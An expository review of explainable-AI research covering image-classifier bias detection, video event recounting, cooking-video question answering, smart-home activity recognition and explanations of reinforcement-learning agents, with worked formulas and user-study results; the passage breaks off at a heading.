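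The participants were novices, and nobody asked them directly whether the AI relied on the background, so they may have noticed more than their ratings show. But an exact repetition is easier to spot than most real cues, such as Müller and Klausing's example of concept images that all happen to show sunny weather. They also cite studies in which concept-based explanations did help people find biases, but those biases involved features that are easy to isolate, such as a watermark.

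### Testing a suspicion

These results may mean that explanations only confirm faults the user already suspects. They may also mean that a user who suspects a fault still needs a way to test that suspicion.

The snow experiment counts against the first reading, because at least 13 students mentioned the snow only after seeing the explanations. A text-classification experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues also counts against it. Their classifier separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94.0% accuracy on its own test data but only 57.3% on new websites, because it relied on things like authors' names. Mechanical Turk workers saw which words LIME marked as important and chose which to delete before retraining. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in total, the classifiers generalised much better. Nobody had told the workers what was wrong, but a name is easy to recognise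 as irrelevant among words about religion.

The second reading fits the image studies better. Telling people about possible cues did not change the median ratings of those with heatmaps, but informed people with TCAV scores rejected the bad classifier. TCAV tests one named cue at a time, while heatmaps don't test any. The test does not have to be interactive, though. The static grid in Sixt's experiment let 95.8% of people rule out the background, presumably because they could see both background colours in every column. Seeing how the classifier behaves with and without the suspected cue seems to be what matters.

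Interactive tools let users make those comparisons themselves. *Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation* (Cabrera, Hohman and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which a user erases part of a picture, software fills the gap, and the new label appears at once. Removing a person from one picture changed the label from "water bottle" to "concert". *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) adds a panel in which developers record a hypothesis, upload edited pictures and see what percentage changed as they expected. The analyst could use such a tool to blur the gravel in a clip and check whether the label "loading" stays the same. She would need to try several clips, since the edit itself can affect the label.

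The support for these tools comes more from demonstrations than from controlled comparisons. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) argues that users should be able to form a hypothesis, edit the image to match it and see it confirmed or refuted. This is sound advice, but it isn't evidence that users succeed. Turek describes a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a trigger that causes wrong labels. The user generates altered pictures, picks out a possible trigger and tests it. Turek reports in his slides that, as of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than automated systems alone, but he gives no figures.

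*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) includes user studies in which people looked for topics on which a vision model often failed. They had 15 or 20 minutes per round, and a topic counted as a bug after eight or ten failures, depending on the task. Overall, 28 of 40 users found bugs. This shows that people can find failures quickly, though they can find a cluster of failures without learning which cue caused them.

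None of this helps a user who never thinks of the right cue. Newer systems try to suggest possible cues automatically. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) has an AI agent list hypotheses about a classifier's biases, run experiments on the classifier and revise the list. *DEXTER* (2025) produces pictures and text that describe what a classifier responds to. For the class "dog sled", none of the five most important features included a sled. Its study with 100 people measured how well the pictures matched the classifier's attention, not whether anyone could use them to find a fault. Even if a list of cues is complete, someone who knows the subject has to decide which ones are spurious. A hospital tag is irrelevant to a child's bone age, but a lay user may not know whether a shadow near the wrist is too.

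## How are video and event classifiers explained, and what do users take from it?

An explanation of a video classifier has to point to moments as well as objects, because events unfold over time. In a 2012 test by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of the events that software had to find was "changing a vehicle tire". Someone loosens the bolts, lifts off one wheel and fits another, and no single frame shows all of that. The software might have responded to any of these steps, to the sound of a wrench, or just to a car at the roadside. If the software uses the order of the steps, the explanation should include the order too, because removing a wheel and fitting one involve the same objects and much the same movements.

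Researchers have explained video classifiers by picking out segments of a clip and naming what the software detected in them, rather than by producing a saliency map for every frame. A two-minute clip at 25 frames a second would need 3,000 maps, which would be little use to DARPA's analyst.

### Recounting an event

NIST runs TRECVID, a yearly series of tests for video-search software. In 2012 it added a pilot task called multimedia event recounting, in which software had to state the evidence that a clip contained a particular event. NIST (2012) said the goal was to let a user analyse the evidence that the software had used to detect the event.

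Users needed this kind of help because detection produced so many false alarms. *SRI-Sarnoff AURORA System at TRECVID 2012* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that, on average, missed 26% of the clips showing an event and wrongly flagged 3% of those that didn't. At these rates, if 100 clips in a collection of 100,000 showed somebody changing a tyre, the system would find 74 of them and also flag about 3,000 others.

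NIST's *TRECVID Multimedia Event Recounting (MER) Evaluation Plan* (2012) defined a recounting as a list of observations in text, such as "red Toyota Camry". Each observation had a type, such as scene, object, person, activity, words, or a sound like a gunshot or a laugh. Software could add the observation's start and end times, its position in the frame, and the software's confidence in it. In the final version of the task, software could also record relationships, such as a man holding a hammer, and group activities into a sequence. The sequence was optional, so a recounting could list every part of an event without giving their order.

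The judges were experienced video analysts and staff of the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributed the test videos. They first read each recounting without seeing the clip and decided which of five events it described: cleaning an appliance, renovating a home, rock climbing, a town hall meeting or working on a metal crafts project. Then they matched six recountings from one system to the six clips they described, all of the same event. The score on each task was the share of correct answers, averaged over events and judges. Random guessing would score 20% on the first task and about 17% on the second.

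The matching task makes up for a weakness in the first task. Entrants had a written description of every event, so their software could make judges think of rock climbing by listing ropes and cliffs, whether or not the clip showed any. In the matching task, that list would not help anyone tell six climbing clips apart.

Neither task tests faithfulness, though, because someone who had watched the clips and knew nothing about the software could write recountings that scored very well on both. Every clip also contained the event, and for one of the two test sets NIST chose clips that all the systems had detected correctly. The judges therefore never had to use the evidence to reject false alarms, the analyst's main problem.

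Cheng and colleagues call their results on identifying the event "very good", but they were entrants judging their own work. The five possible events were also so different that one or two telling words would often be enough to identify the right one.

The scoring rules from NIST (2013) came closer to the analyst's work. They measured the share of clips that judges labelled correctly and the time judges took, as a percentage of the clips' running time. A judge who needs 30 seconds for a two-minute clip scores 25%. Time matters because a recounting that takes longer to review than the clip saves no work. Judges also rated how well the text of each observation described the snippet of video it referred to. *The 2013 SESAME Multimedia Event Detection and Recounting System* reports the best score on this rating. Its developers attribute the score to selecting the most informative interval of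 the video before choosing which concepts to display from it. But a description can fit a snippet well even if the snippet had no effect on the detector.

### Tying the evidence to the score

Cheng and colleagues did connect their recountings to the detector's arithmetic. They collected more than 1,800 concepts, including actions such as "person climbing", and used a separate detector for each. A detector scans the clip in short windows, and in the simplest version the software keeps only its highest score. An event classifier then compares the clip's concept scores with those of stored training clips:

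f(x) = Σₗ αₗ Σᵢ min(xᵢ, xᵢˡ) + b

Here xᵢ is the score of concept i in the new clip and xᵢˡ is its score in stored clip l. The weight αₗ is positive for stored clips that show the event and negative for the others, and b is a constant. Changing the order of the sums gives each concept its own contribution:

hᵢ(x) = Σₗ αₗ min(xᵢ, xᵢˡ)

f(x) = Σᵢ hᵢ(x) + b

The software sorts the contributions and reports the largest. Suppose there are two stored clips, a tyre change with weight 1 and a parked car with weight −1. The tyre change scores 0.9 for "wheel" and 0.6 for "kneeling", and the parked car scores 0.7 and 0.1. A new clip scores 0.8 for "wheel" and 0.5 for "kneeling". The wheel contributes 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and the kneeling contributes 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Sorting by confidence would wrongly put the wheel first, although the kneeling contributed four times as much to the label.

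Yu, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Multimedia Event Recounting with Concept Based Representation*, say that their approach recovers each concept's contribution exactly. Even so, a list of concepts can leave out part of what produced a decision. Cheng and colleagues' main detection entry, for example, also used thousands of unnamed colour, texture and motion features.

The explanation also omits the order of events, because the classifier keeps only each concept's highest score and discards when the concept occurred. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their concept features do not capture an event's temporal structure. A recounting that described the bolts, then the old wheel, then the new one would be easier to follow, but it would be unfaithful because it would imply that the classifier used that order.

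### Questions about cooking videos

DARPA's program produced a more demanding test of explanations for video. According to Gunning and Aha, a team led by the University of Texas at Dallas was developing probabilistic models that could answer queries and explain the answers, with cooking videos as one test problem. Nourani, Roy and colleagues built an explanation interface around such a model and tested it with users in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020). They chose cooking because people need no special training to judge, for example, whether somebody has cut an orange.

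The system has two stages. A 22-layer network looks at each frame separately and decides which of 28 action, object and location labels apply. A probabilistic model then corrects these labels using how labels tend to occur together and follow one another over time. Nourani and colleagues measured accuracy as the number of labels shared by the predicted and true sets, divided by the number that appear in either. The second stage raised accuracy only from 0.861 to 0.869. Both figures come from frames of the same 17 videos that supplied the training frames, so they are a poor guide to how well the system would work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

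The second layer's main purpose is to answer questions in a form that people can inspect. A user asks, "Did the person cut the orange on the plate?" The system turns this into an action, an object and a location (cut, orange, plate) and searches for the parts of the video most likely to contain all three. Besides the answer, the interface shows:

- bars under the video's progress bar that mark the relevant segments, so that a click on one jumps to that moment
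- a score from 0 to 1 for each detected action, object and location in the selected segment
- the three most likely combinations of these components, with the likeliest at the top.

If the system wrongly answers no, the user might see "cut, orange, cutting board" at the top of the list and immediately spot the mistake. The explanation starts from the network's labels, so it is faithful to the second layer but does not show why the first layer, the network, detected a cutting board.

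### Accurate and inaccurate explanations

Nourani and colleagues recruited 160 people on Mechanical Turk and assigned 40 to each of four versions of the system. The first version was only a video player. The second added the system's answers, and the third added both the answers and their real explanations. The fourth showed the same answers with explanations from other queries, after the researchers had checked that these explanations weren't helpful by accident. After quality checks, 156 people remained.

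Participants answered 20 yes-or-no questions about four videos. The system was right on 16 of them, and everyone learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows the direction of each statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | Errors | Time per question | Agreement with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real explanations against answers only | Fewer | Less | Higher |
| Real explanations against video player only | Fewer | Less | Not applicable |
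| Wrong explanations against answers only | More | Less | Lower |
| Wrong explanations against video player only | More | No clear difference | Not applicable |
| Real explanations against wrong ones | Fewer | No clear difference | Higher |

The system's answers alone did not make people significantly faster or more accurate than the video player did. People benefited from the system only when they had the real explanations. With the wrong explanations, they did worse than people who had no AI, even though the system was still right 80% of the time.

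Nourani and colleagues conclude that the wrong explanations made people distrust good answers. The averages bear this out. Let r be the share of the system's right answers that a participant accepts and w the share of its wrong answers that he accepts. Since the questions are yes-or-no, his agreement with the system (A) and his own accuracy (C) are

A = 0.8r + 0.2w

C = 0.8r + 0.2(1 − w)

Adding these gives A + C = 1.6r + 0.2. People with wrong explanations had lower agreement and lower accuracy than people with answers only, so r was almost certainly lower too, meaning they rejected more of the right answers. Subtracting gives A − C = 0.4w − 0.2, so w was higher if accuracy fell further than agreement. They may therefore also have accepted more of the wrong answers, and the researchers' statement that they were not over-relying on the system is too strong.

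The same reasoning applies to the real explanations, which raised both agreement and accuracy. People who saw them accepted more right answers. Nourani and colleagues also say the explanations let people recognise the system's errors. That may be true, but these averages don't establish it.

The explanations may have worked mainly by directing users to the right part of the video. A user who clicks on a segment and sees an orange under a knife can answer the question without knowing how the system works. A segment from another query would take the user to the wrong moment, where he would see no orange and answer no. This would explain why both groups with explanations were faster than people who had only the answers. Nourani and colleagues suggest instead that people with wrong explanations lost trust and dismissed the answers quickly, or lost interest and rushed. We can't tell from the experiment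 which account is right, because the segments and component scores were always shown together.

The wrong explanations were also obviously wrong, because they were for a different question. A user asking about an orange might see the components of washing a carrot. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about explanations that are false but persuasive, and users' reactions to an obvious mismatch are weak evidence of how they would react to persuasive ones.

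People rated each explanation's helpfulness as they went along. The group with wrong explanations rated fewer of them helpful than the other group did, but the gap was only about half a standard deviation, as estimated from the test statistic. That is surprisingly small for explanations that had nothing to do with the question, and it suggests that helpfulness ratings are a poor way to find out whether an explanation is true.

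### Better answers without better understanding

After the 20 questions, participants did a forward simulation task, in which they saw 20 new questions about new videos, without the system's answers or explanations, and predicted what the system would answer and whether it would be right. Participants who had used only the video player skipped this task because they had never seen the system's answers.

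The three remaining groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the system's answers, how often they expected it to be right, or how accurate they estimated it to be in a questionnaire afterwards. The explanations clearly affected how well people did their task but had no detectable effect on whether they understood the system.

Nourani and colleagues suspect that participants hadn't seen enough of the system. It made only four mistakes in the first part, which gave participants very little to learn from about the kind of mistakes it makes. They recommend longer studies that show more of the system's weaknesses. The test was probably not very sensitive either. As with the wolves and huskies, participants could score well by working out the true answers themselves, and the researchers do not report balancing the system's right and wrong answers to prevent this.

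The estimates of accuracy are harder to reconcile with earlier work. In a 2019 experiment that Nourani and colleagues describe, people saw the output of a fictitious image classifier with explanations that made sense, explanations that made no sense to a person, or no explanations. Those who saw the senseless explanations significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy compared with both other groups. No similar effect appeared with the cooking videos. This may be because participants learned the correct answer to every cooking question, so they could keep a rough count of the system's successes and had less need to judge it by its explanations. If so, bad explanations harm a system's reputation most when users rarely find out who was right, as with the analyst, who may never learn what a clip showed.

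In another 2020 experiment on video analysis, the same research group varied the order in which people met the system's correct and incorrect outputs. Nourani and colleagues report that this order affected people's mental models and performance more than the explanations did. An analyst whose first few clips are easy could thus end up with a different idea of the software from a colleague who started with hard ones, even if both read the same kind of explanation. The study with wrong explanations shuffled the videos, and the questions within each video, separately for each participant. Shuffling keeps the order from favouring one group, but the order can still influence individuals, which would make differences in understanding between the groups harder to detect.

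### Sentences about a smart home

Some activity classifiers use sensor signals instead of images. A smart home, for example, infers what its occupant is doing from sensors around the house and acts on the result, such as by turning off the lights when it infers that she has gone to bed. *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (Das, Nishimura and colleagues, 2021) cites some odd errors: one system mistook 6% of tooth-brushing for sleeping, and another mistook 13% of work for relaxing. In the paper's own scenario, a caregiver remotely monitors an older person who lives alone. The caregiver can't check the system's label against a video, so the explanation may be the only evidence she has.

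Das and colleagues trained a network on sensor records from a real household. They applied several general-purpose explanation methods, including LIME, to find the sensor readings that contributed most to each label. These methods produce a list of codes such as "M026, M017, T002", which would mean nothing to a caregiver, so the software fits the readings into a sentence template.

The most successful method was SHAP, which uses a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. It adds the readings in every possible order, records how much each one changes the label's score, and averages the changes for each reading. Suppose the score for "sleeping" is 0.1 with neither of two readings, 0.5 with only movement in the bedroom, 0.2 with only a quiet kitchen, and 0.9 with both. The bedroom reading adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its share is 0.55. The kitchen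 reading adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is 0.25. Together, the shares equal the total rise in the score, 0.8. Unlike occlusion, SHAP also gives credit to both clues when either is enough for the label, as with the truck's two wheels.

The researchers judged SHAP's explanations accurate 92% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure what anyone learned from them. Everyday users in the study preferred an explanation in words to a label alone in 84% of the scenarios sampled. No single method was preferred throughout, and Das and colleagues recommend SHAP based on a balance of accuracy, computing time and preference.

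The study also measured people's confidence in the classifier, which some explanation methods raised and others lowered. A caregiver should lose confidence when an explanation exposes a wrong label and gain it when the label is correct, so neither result is good or bad in itself. The research questions for users concerned preference and confidence, which would not show whether a caregiver could predict when the classifier will next mistake tooth-brushing for sleep. Das and colleagues cite the cooking study as establishing that accurate explanations can improve people's understanding of the system as well as their performance. Its results support the claim about performance, but people showed no improvement in understanding on the prediction task.

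## How are a trained agent's decisions explained to users?

DARPA's drone operator has a harder task than its video analyst because the system he supervises keeps acting. A classifier is finished once it outputs a label, but an agent's action changes the situation in which it has to act next.

### States, actions and values

In reinforcement learning, a state is the situation at one moment, such as the position of every object in a video game. The agent takes an action, which leads to a new state and sometimes to a reward, a number that designers make positive for results they want and negative for results they don't. Many agents learn to estimate the value of each action a in each state s, written Q(s,a). This is the total reward to expect if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy:

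Q(s,a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and E is the average over chance events. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now adds 8.1. Once trained, the agent picks the action with the highest value.

Agents are harder to explain than classifiers, partly because an action may make sense only given what follows it. A racing agent that swerves may be heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle, and the value of the swerve is a single number that doesn't show which.

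Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that reinforcement learning has no labelled correct answers, and that training maximises an agent's total reward over a whole episode, not the quality of its next action. A user who sees a strange move can't easily tell whether the agent has made a mistake or is preparing for a later move.

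### Saliency maps on game frames

Researchers first borrowed the saliency map from image classification. Software can explain a chess program's move, for example, by removing one piece at a time and measuring how the program's values change. For a video game, it can blur one patch of the screen at a time instead.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) found that earlier maps of this kind highlighted too much. In one chess position, white moves a bishop to trap a black rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but the earlier methods highlighted it because removing it makes all of white's moves worse.

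Their method, SARFA, measures how much a piece matters to the chosen move in particular. It first turns the values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s,â) = exp Q(s,â) / Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Here â is the chosen move. The software computes Δp, the fall in this share when it removes a piece. It also computes D, a measure of how much the removal rearranges the shares among the other moves, and turns it into K = 1/(1 + D). The saliency of the piece is

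S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

which is high only if both K and Δp are high.

Suppose the chosen move has a value of 2 and the two alternatives each have a value of 1. Removing a knight lowers the chosen move's value to 0 and doesn't change the others, so the knight scores 0.59. Removing the queen lowers all three values by 1, which keeps their shares the same, so the queen scores 0. If the software had subtracted the chosen move's new value from its old one, the queen would have scored half as much as the knight.

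K is meant to lower the scores of pieces that matter only to other moves, but it sometimes lowers them too little. If removing a pawn raises the value of one alternative move from 1 to 3, the pawn still scores 0.46, even though the chosen move's value hasn't changed. The problem is smaller when there are many possible moves, as in most chess positions, but some video games have only a handful of actions.

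### Stories about the maps

Even a well-focused saliency map leaves the viewer to work out what the agent was doing. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers had interpreted such maps and found 46 claims across 11 papers. In all 46, the researchers treated the highlighted area as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested at all, such as a claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

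Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by moving objects in a modifiable version of Atari games and recomputing the maps.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The maps highlight a tunnel through the wall, but the highlight depends heavily on where the tunnel is on the screen. When the researchers shifted or mirrored the wall, the highlight did not follow the tunnel. It should have followed if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, as a popular account suggests.

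In Amidar, a maze game, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. One explanation was that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. These changes damaged the agent's play to different degrees, but the maps highlighted the score much as before. The score did affect the agent, as the maps implied, but the maps didn't show how it did so or how much a given change would matter.

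The third story was that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to get brighter on the map as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its brightness. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. They tested only two games and one agent design, and did not test SARFA, so they haven't shown that every map misleads. Their more general recommendation is that viewers state what they infer from a map as a testable claim, such as "these objects are highlighted, so the agent has learned this feature, which leads to this behaviour". A researcher can then change the game to check the claim, but an operator watching a recorded flight usually has no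 way to test it.

### Splitting the value into reasons

Reward decomposition explains a choice by what the agent stands to gain and lose. Designers often build the reward by adding up several kinds of reward, and if they keep these separate during training, the agent can learn a separate value for each kind c:

Q(s,a) = Σ꜀ Q꜀(s,a)

Take an agent that can collect treasure but may run into danger:

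| | Treasure | Danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| Action B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A minus B | +5 | −3 | +2 |

A user who sees only the totals learns just that the agent prefers A. If she sees the parts, she also learns that it prefers A because 5 more treasure outweighs 3 more danger, and she can then disagree with that trade.

A real agent's preference can also depend almost entirely on one reward. In the Atari game Gopher, an agent preferred moving left to moving left while firing. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that moving left was better by 0.396 for the reward connected with the gopher and worse by only 0.047 for the reward connected with the ground.

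The parts add up to the number the agent uses to choose, so the bars are faithful to that choice. But the parts are predictions that can be wrong, and their meaning depends on how the agent learns them. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, show what can go wrong when the agent learns each part independently. In a small grid world, their agent stood directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall. The bars showed that its value for gold was based on later collecting gold, while its value for treasure was based on collecting the treasure. Each value was based on the future that was best for that reward alone, so the total described a future that the agent would never carry out.

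Their remedy is to make all the parts assume the same next action. After each step, the software moves each part's value towards

r꜀ + γQ꜀(s′,a⁺)

where s′ is the new state and a⁺ is the action with the highest total there. They prove that, when the software keeps a separate entry for every state and action, this leads to the correct values for each part. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, though in the grid world their network version came very close to the true values.

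A different training method caused a subtler problem in a strategy game that Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built for *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. Their agent's bars showed large expected penalties for harming its own side, often even when the move was an attack on an enemy. Yet the trained agent never seemed to attack its own side if it had another option. It had learned its values while still making random exploratory moves, some of which hit friends, and the values still included that risk. The bars accurately displayed the agent's estimates, but someone could easily have taken them as a forecast of what it would do.

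There can also be too many bars. Juozapaitis and colleagues divide the reward for landing a simulated spacecraft into eight kinds, including fuel, speed and the angle of the craft. To shorten the list, they define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Suppose A beats B by 5 on treasure, 2 on speed and 1 on fuel, and loses by 3 on danger and 1 on noise. The disadvantages total 4, so treasure alone outweighs them. The method then adds the fewest disadvantages needed to show why every listed advantage is necessary, here danger, so the user sees two bars instead of five.

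All this requires a reward that can be split into parts people understand. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system in which a language model reads the reward function's code, identifies meaningful parts and rewrites the code to report them separately. This saves the designer some work, but someone still has to check that the model has split the reward sensibly.

### Choosing which moments to show

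The methods described so far explain one decision at a time. The operator also wants to know how the drone behaves in general. Watching it for hours would be a poor way to find out, because most of what it does is routine.

A policy summary is a short selection of an agent's behaviour chosen to show how it acts in general. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare it to the videos that sports scouts compile, except that a good summary should include failures too. Their algorithm gives each state an importance score:

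I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

If the best action in a state is worth 10 and the worst is worth −10, the state's importance is the difference, 20. If the best is worth 5 and the worst is worth 3, the importance is 2. The software shows the first state before the second because a mistake there would be far worse. In Pac-Man, important states include those where a ghost is close or a power pill is within reach.

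To make a summary, the software runs the agent through simulated games and keeps the most important states. It cuts a clip around each one so that users can see what led to the decision and what followed. In their experiments, Amir and Amir used 50 games to choose five clips of 40 states each. A variant of the algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids repetitive summaries, such as five nearly identical escapes from the same ghost, by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeping whichever is more important.

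The importance score has some odd consequences, several of which Amir and Amir acknowledge. One very bad action is enough to make a state look important, even if the agent would never take it. If the actions are worth 10, 9 and −10, the state scores 20, although the agent is choosing between two almost equal options. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses a later version of the score, the gap between the best and second-best actions, which would be 1 here. Neither version suits every purpose, since an operator who worries about disasters may well want to see the state with the −10.

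The score also depends on the agent's own values. A badly trained agent may fail to recognise a dangerous state as important, so the summary could leave out what the user needs to see. Users also can't tell from the clips how often high-stakes moments occur, because the clips are chosen for their stakes. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that important states are not necessarily good examples of the states an agent is trying to reach.

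*I Don't Think So* summarises two agents by selecting moments where they would choose different actions, which suits a user choosing between them. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines HIGHLIGHTS-style summaries with reward bars, so users see some of the agent's reasons as well as its behaviour. *From Actions to Words* (2025) summarises a policy in text instead of clips.

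### "Why not B?"

People who ask why an agent did something usually have an alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) calls the action taken the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". It argues that non-experts mostly want to know what results the agent expects from its behaviour and whether it counts them as good or bad. A contrastive explanation covers only the results that differ between the fact and the foil.

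Reward bars let users compare actions by their gains and losses. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) compares them by the events expected to follow. Its agents learn what to expect after each action, and the software subtracts the expectations for the second-best action from those for the best. In a simple taxi game, the results from a deep network were noticeably fuzzier than those from an agent that stored its values in a table, but they pointed to a similar intention.

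Causal models add the steps between an action and its results. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), the software answers questions using an "action influence model", a diagram of how the agent's actions affect the things that matter in the game. For StarCraft II, the diagram had four actions and nine quantities, such as the number of barracks and of destroyed enemy units. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reproduces an answer to why the agent didn't build barracks. The user learns that building a supply depot was more desirable because the goal is to have more destroyed units and buildings, but she still has to work out how a supply depot contributes to that goal.

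Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) object in *CausalXRL* that experts have to draw the diagram in advance. They add that tying its arrows to actions produces trivial explanations in games with many units. For example, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base shows only that attacking units attack.

Their own system learns its diagram from recorded games. Experts choose the quantities, such as the number of workers or enemy barracks. For each pair of quantities, the software estimates how changing one affects the other when the rest stay the same. It draws an arrow if the central 95% of its estimates lie on one side of zero. The estimates are reliable only if the experts haven't left out anything important.

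These diagrams describe how the game unfolds, which the agent's network may not represent in the same way. Barracks can lead to more soldiers even if the agent avoided barracks for a reason unrelated to soldiers. Contrastive answers are easier to trust when the agent follows written rules, which a trained network does not have. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, describe a program that schedules hospital nurses and incurs penalties for breaking rules, such as a penalty of 7 when a night shift that needs three nurses has only one. When a user asks why a nurse is working that night, the program can work out what would have happened otherwise and report which rule the schedule would have broken.

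### Telling users only what they are missing

Model reconciliation explains an agent's decision by correcting the user's picture of the task. Suppose an operator expects a drone to fly straight through a valley, but it goes around the ridge. Unlike the operator's picture, the drone's information includes strong wind in the valley, a new radio mast and a heavier load. The software looks for the smallest correction to the operator's picture that would make the ridge route the best choice. If adding the wind is enough, the software mentions only the wind.

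In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Model Transforms*, Finkelstein, Liu and Schlot (2022) describe the general aim of explanation as reconciling an agent's behaviour with what an observer anticipated. Focusing on that difference keeps explanations short and addresses the source of the user's surprise. They note that many approaches rely on expert knowledge that may not be available.

The software also needs a model of what the user believes. Gunning and Aha report that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished "reflexive" explanations, which ignore the user's beliefs, from "rational" ones, which the system selects using a model of those beliefs. If that model is wrong, the operator may get a correction he doesn't need and remain puzzled. Agents trained by trial and error are harder to explain this way, because many learn only the values of actions and have no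 separate description of wind or masts that software could compare with the operator's.

### Forecasts and similar episodes

A single value doesn't show when the agent expects its reward. Without discounting, a value of 5 could mean 5 points now or 1 point in each of the next five steps. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) describe this loss of timing as a key challenge for understanding agents. They explain each action by the sequence of outcomes it should lead to.

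*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits Q into the reward expected at each future step. Towers and colleagues tested a version that covers the next 40 steps, with a chart and a description in words. They had trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals. One received half a point for every step it survived, and another lost half a point for every step, so that it would try to die quickly. A forecast of steady small losses clearly indicates that the agent has the second goal. But a forecast of occasional gains could come from eating dots or ghosts, because the chart shows when the reward should arrive but not its source. *TalkToAgent* can split the expected reward by source or by time.

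Users can also watch what the agent did in a similar situation. The software searches the agent's training for an observation like the current one and plays a video of what came next. This resembles showing the nearest neighbours of a photograph, but the video is useful because it shows what followed. If Ms. Pac-Man went straight for a power pill and then chased the ghosts, the user has a good idea of why the agent went for the pill.

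Two similar frames can lead to different outcomes, especially when they differ in a small detail such as which way a ghost is facing. The agent's policy also changes during training, so an early clip might show a habit the agent has since lost. A designer would do better to use clips from late in training or to record new ones.

### Rationales in plain language

Many users would rather read a sentence than a chart. One way to generate written explanations is to ask people to explain their moves aloud while they play a game, then train a language model on their comments. Given the agent's situation and action, the model writes what a person might have said, such as "I moved left because a car was coming."

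Such a rationale may have nothing to do with the agent's policy. Suppose that two of the four Ms. Pac-Man agents in Towers' experiment, one trained to survive and one trained to die, both turn left in the same position. A model given only the position and the action can't tell them apart, so it might write that both are avoiding a ghost, which would be the opposite of the truth for the agent trained to die. The written justifications for bird photographs had the same weakness, but it is harder to notice with an agent because the user can't check a claim about a goal against the picture.

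A safer design has the language model report measurements. In *TalkToAgent*, the language model works with other software that measures how much each input contributed to an action or what reward the agent expects. The figures come from the agent itself, though the language model could still misdescribe them. Towers and colleagues also tested sentences that described only the agent's next action, which can be accurate but give no reason for it. Agents that are themselves language models can write about their own behaviour, which also raises the question of whether those accounts are faithful.

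### Replays, charts and menus

Because an agent's decisions form a sequence, most interfaces are built around a replay. In the interface by Juozapaitis and colleagues, the user steps through a recorded run. At any point she can pick two actions and see the bars for each, the differences between them and the shortened list of reasons. She can also load several agents and compare their choices in the same state.

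Anderson and colleagues put the game map, saliency maps, reward bars and an area for questions to the participant on one screen. They told participants that the saliency maps were like where the AI's eyeballs fall, and that the bars were its prediction of its future score. The display could get crowded. With four possible targets and six kinds of reward, one decision had 24 bars, and the software computed saliency maps for each bar to show the effects of five properties of the objects.

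The interface in *Why? Why not? When?* (2021) starts with an overview. Bar charts show how often the agent takes each action and receives each reward. Another panel shows each state as a circle, coloured by the action the agent chose and placed near similar states. This lets users spot clusters where the agent always does the same thing. The user selects some states, follows the agent's path from one of them to the end, and asks one of the three questions in the title. A menu like this limits her to questions that the software can answer. The free-text questions in *TalkToAgent* are more natural, but the language model has to infer which kind of explanation she wants.

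DARPA planned to debrief a drone operator on an autonomous agent's decisions in an after-action review of simulated missions, after which the operator would decide which future tasks to delegate to the agent. A review can't stop a mistake in progress, but it gives the operator more time than he would usually have during a flight to replay a decision and examine the alternatives.

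## Do explanations help people understand a trained agent?

People who have just read an explanation of an agent's behaviour often can't say what the agent is trying to do. Towers and colleagues showed 100 people positions from Ms. Pac-Man, each with an explanation of the agent's decision, and asked them to choose the agent's goal from a list of four. They chose correctly 53.0% of the time with the best of the four explanation methods and 22.5% of the time with the worst. Guessing would score 25%.

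### Naming the goal

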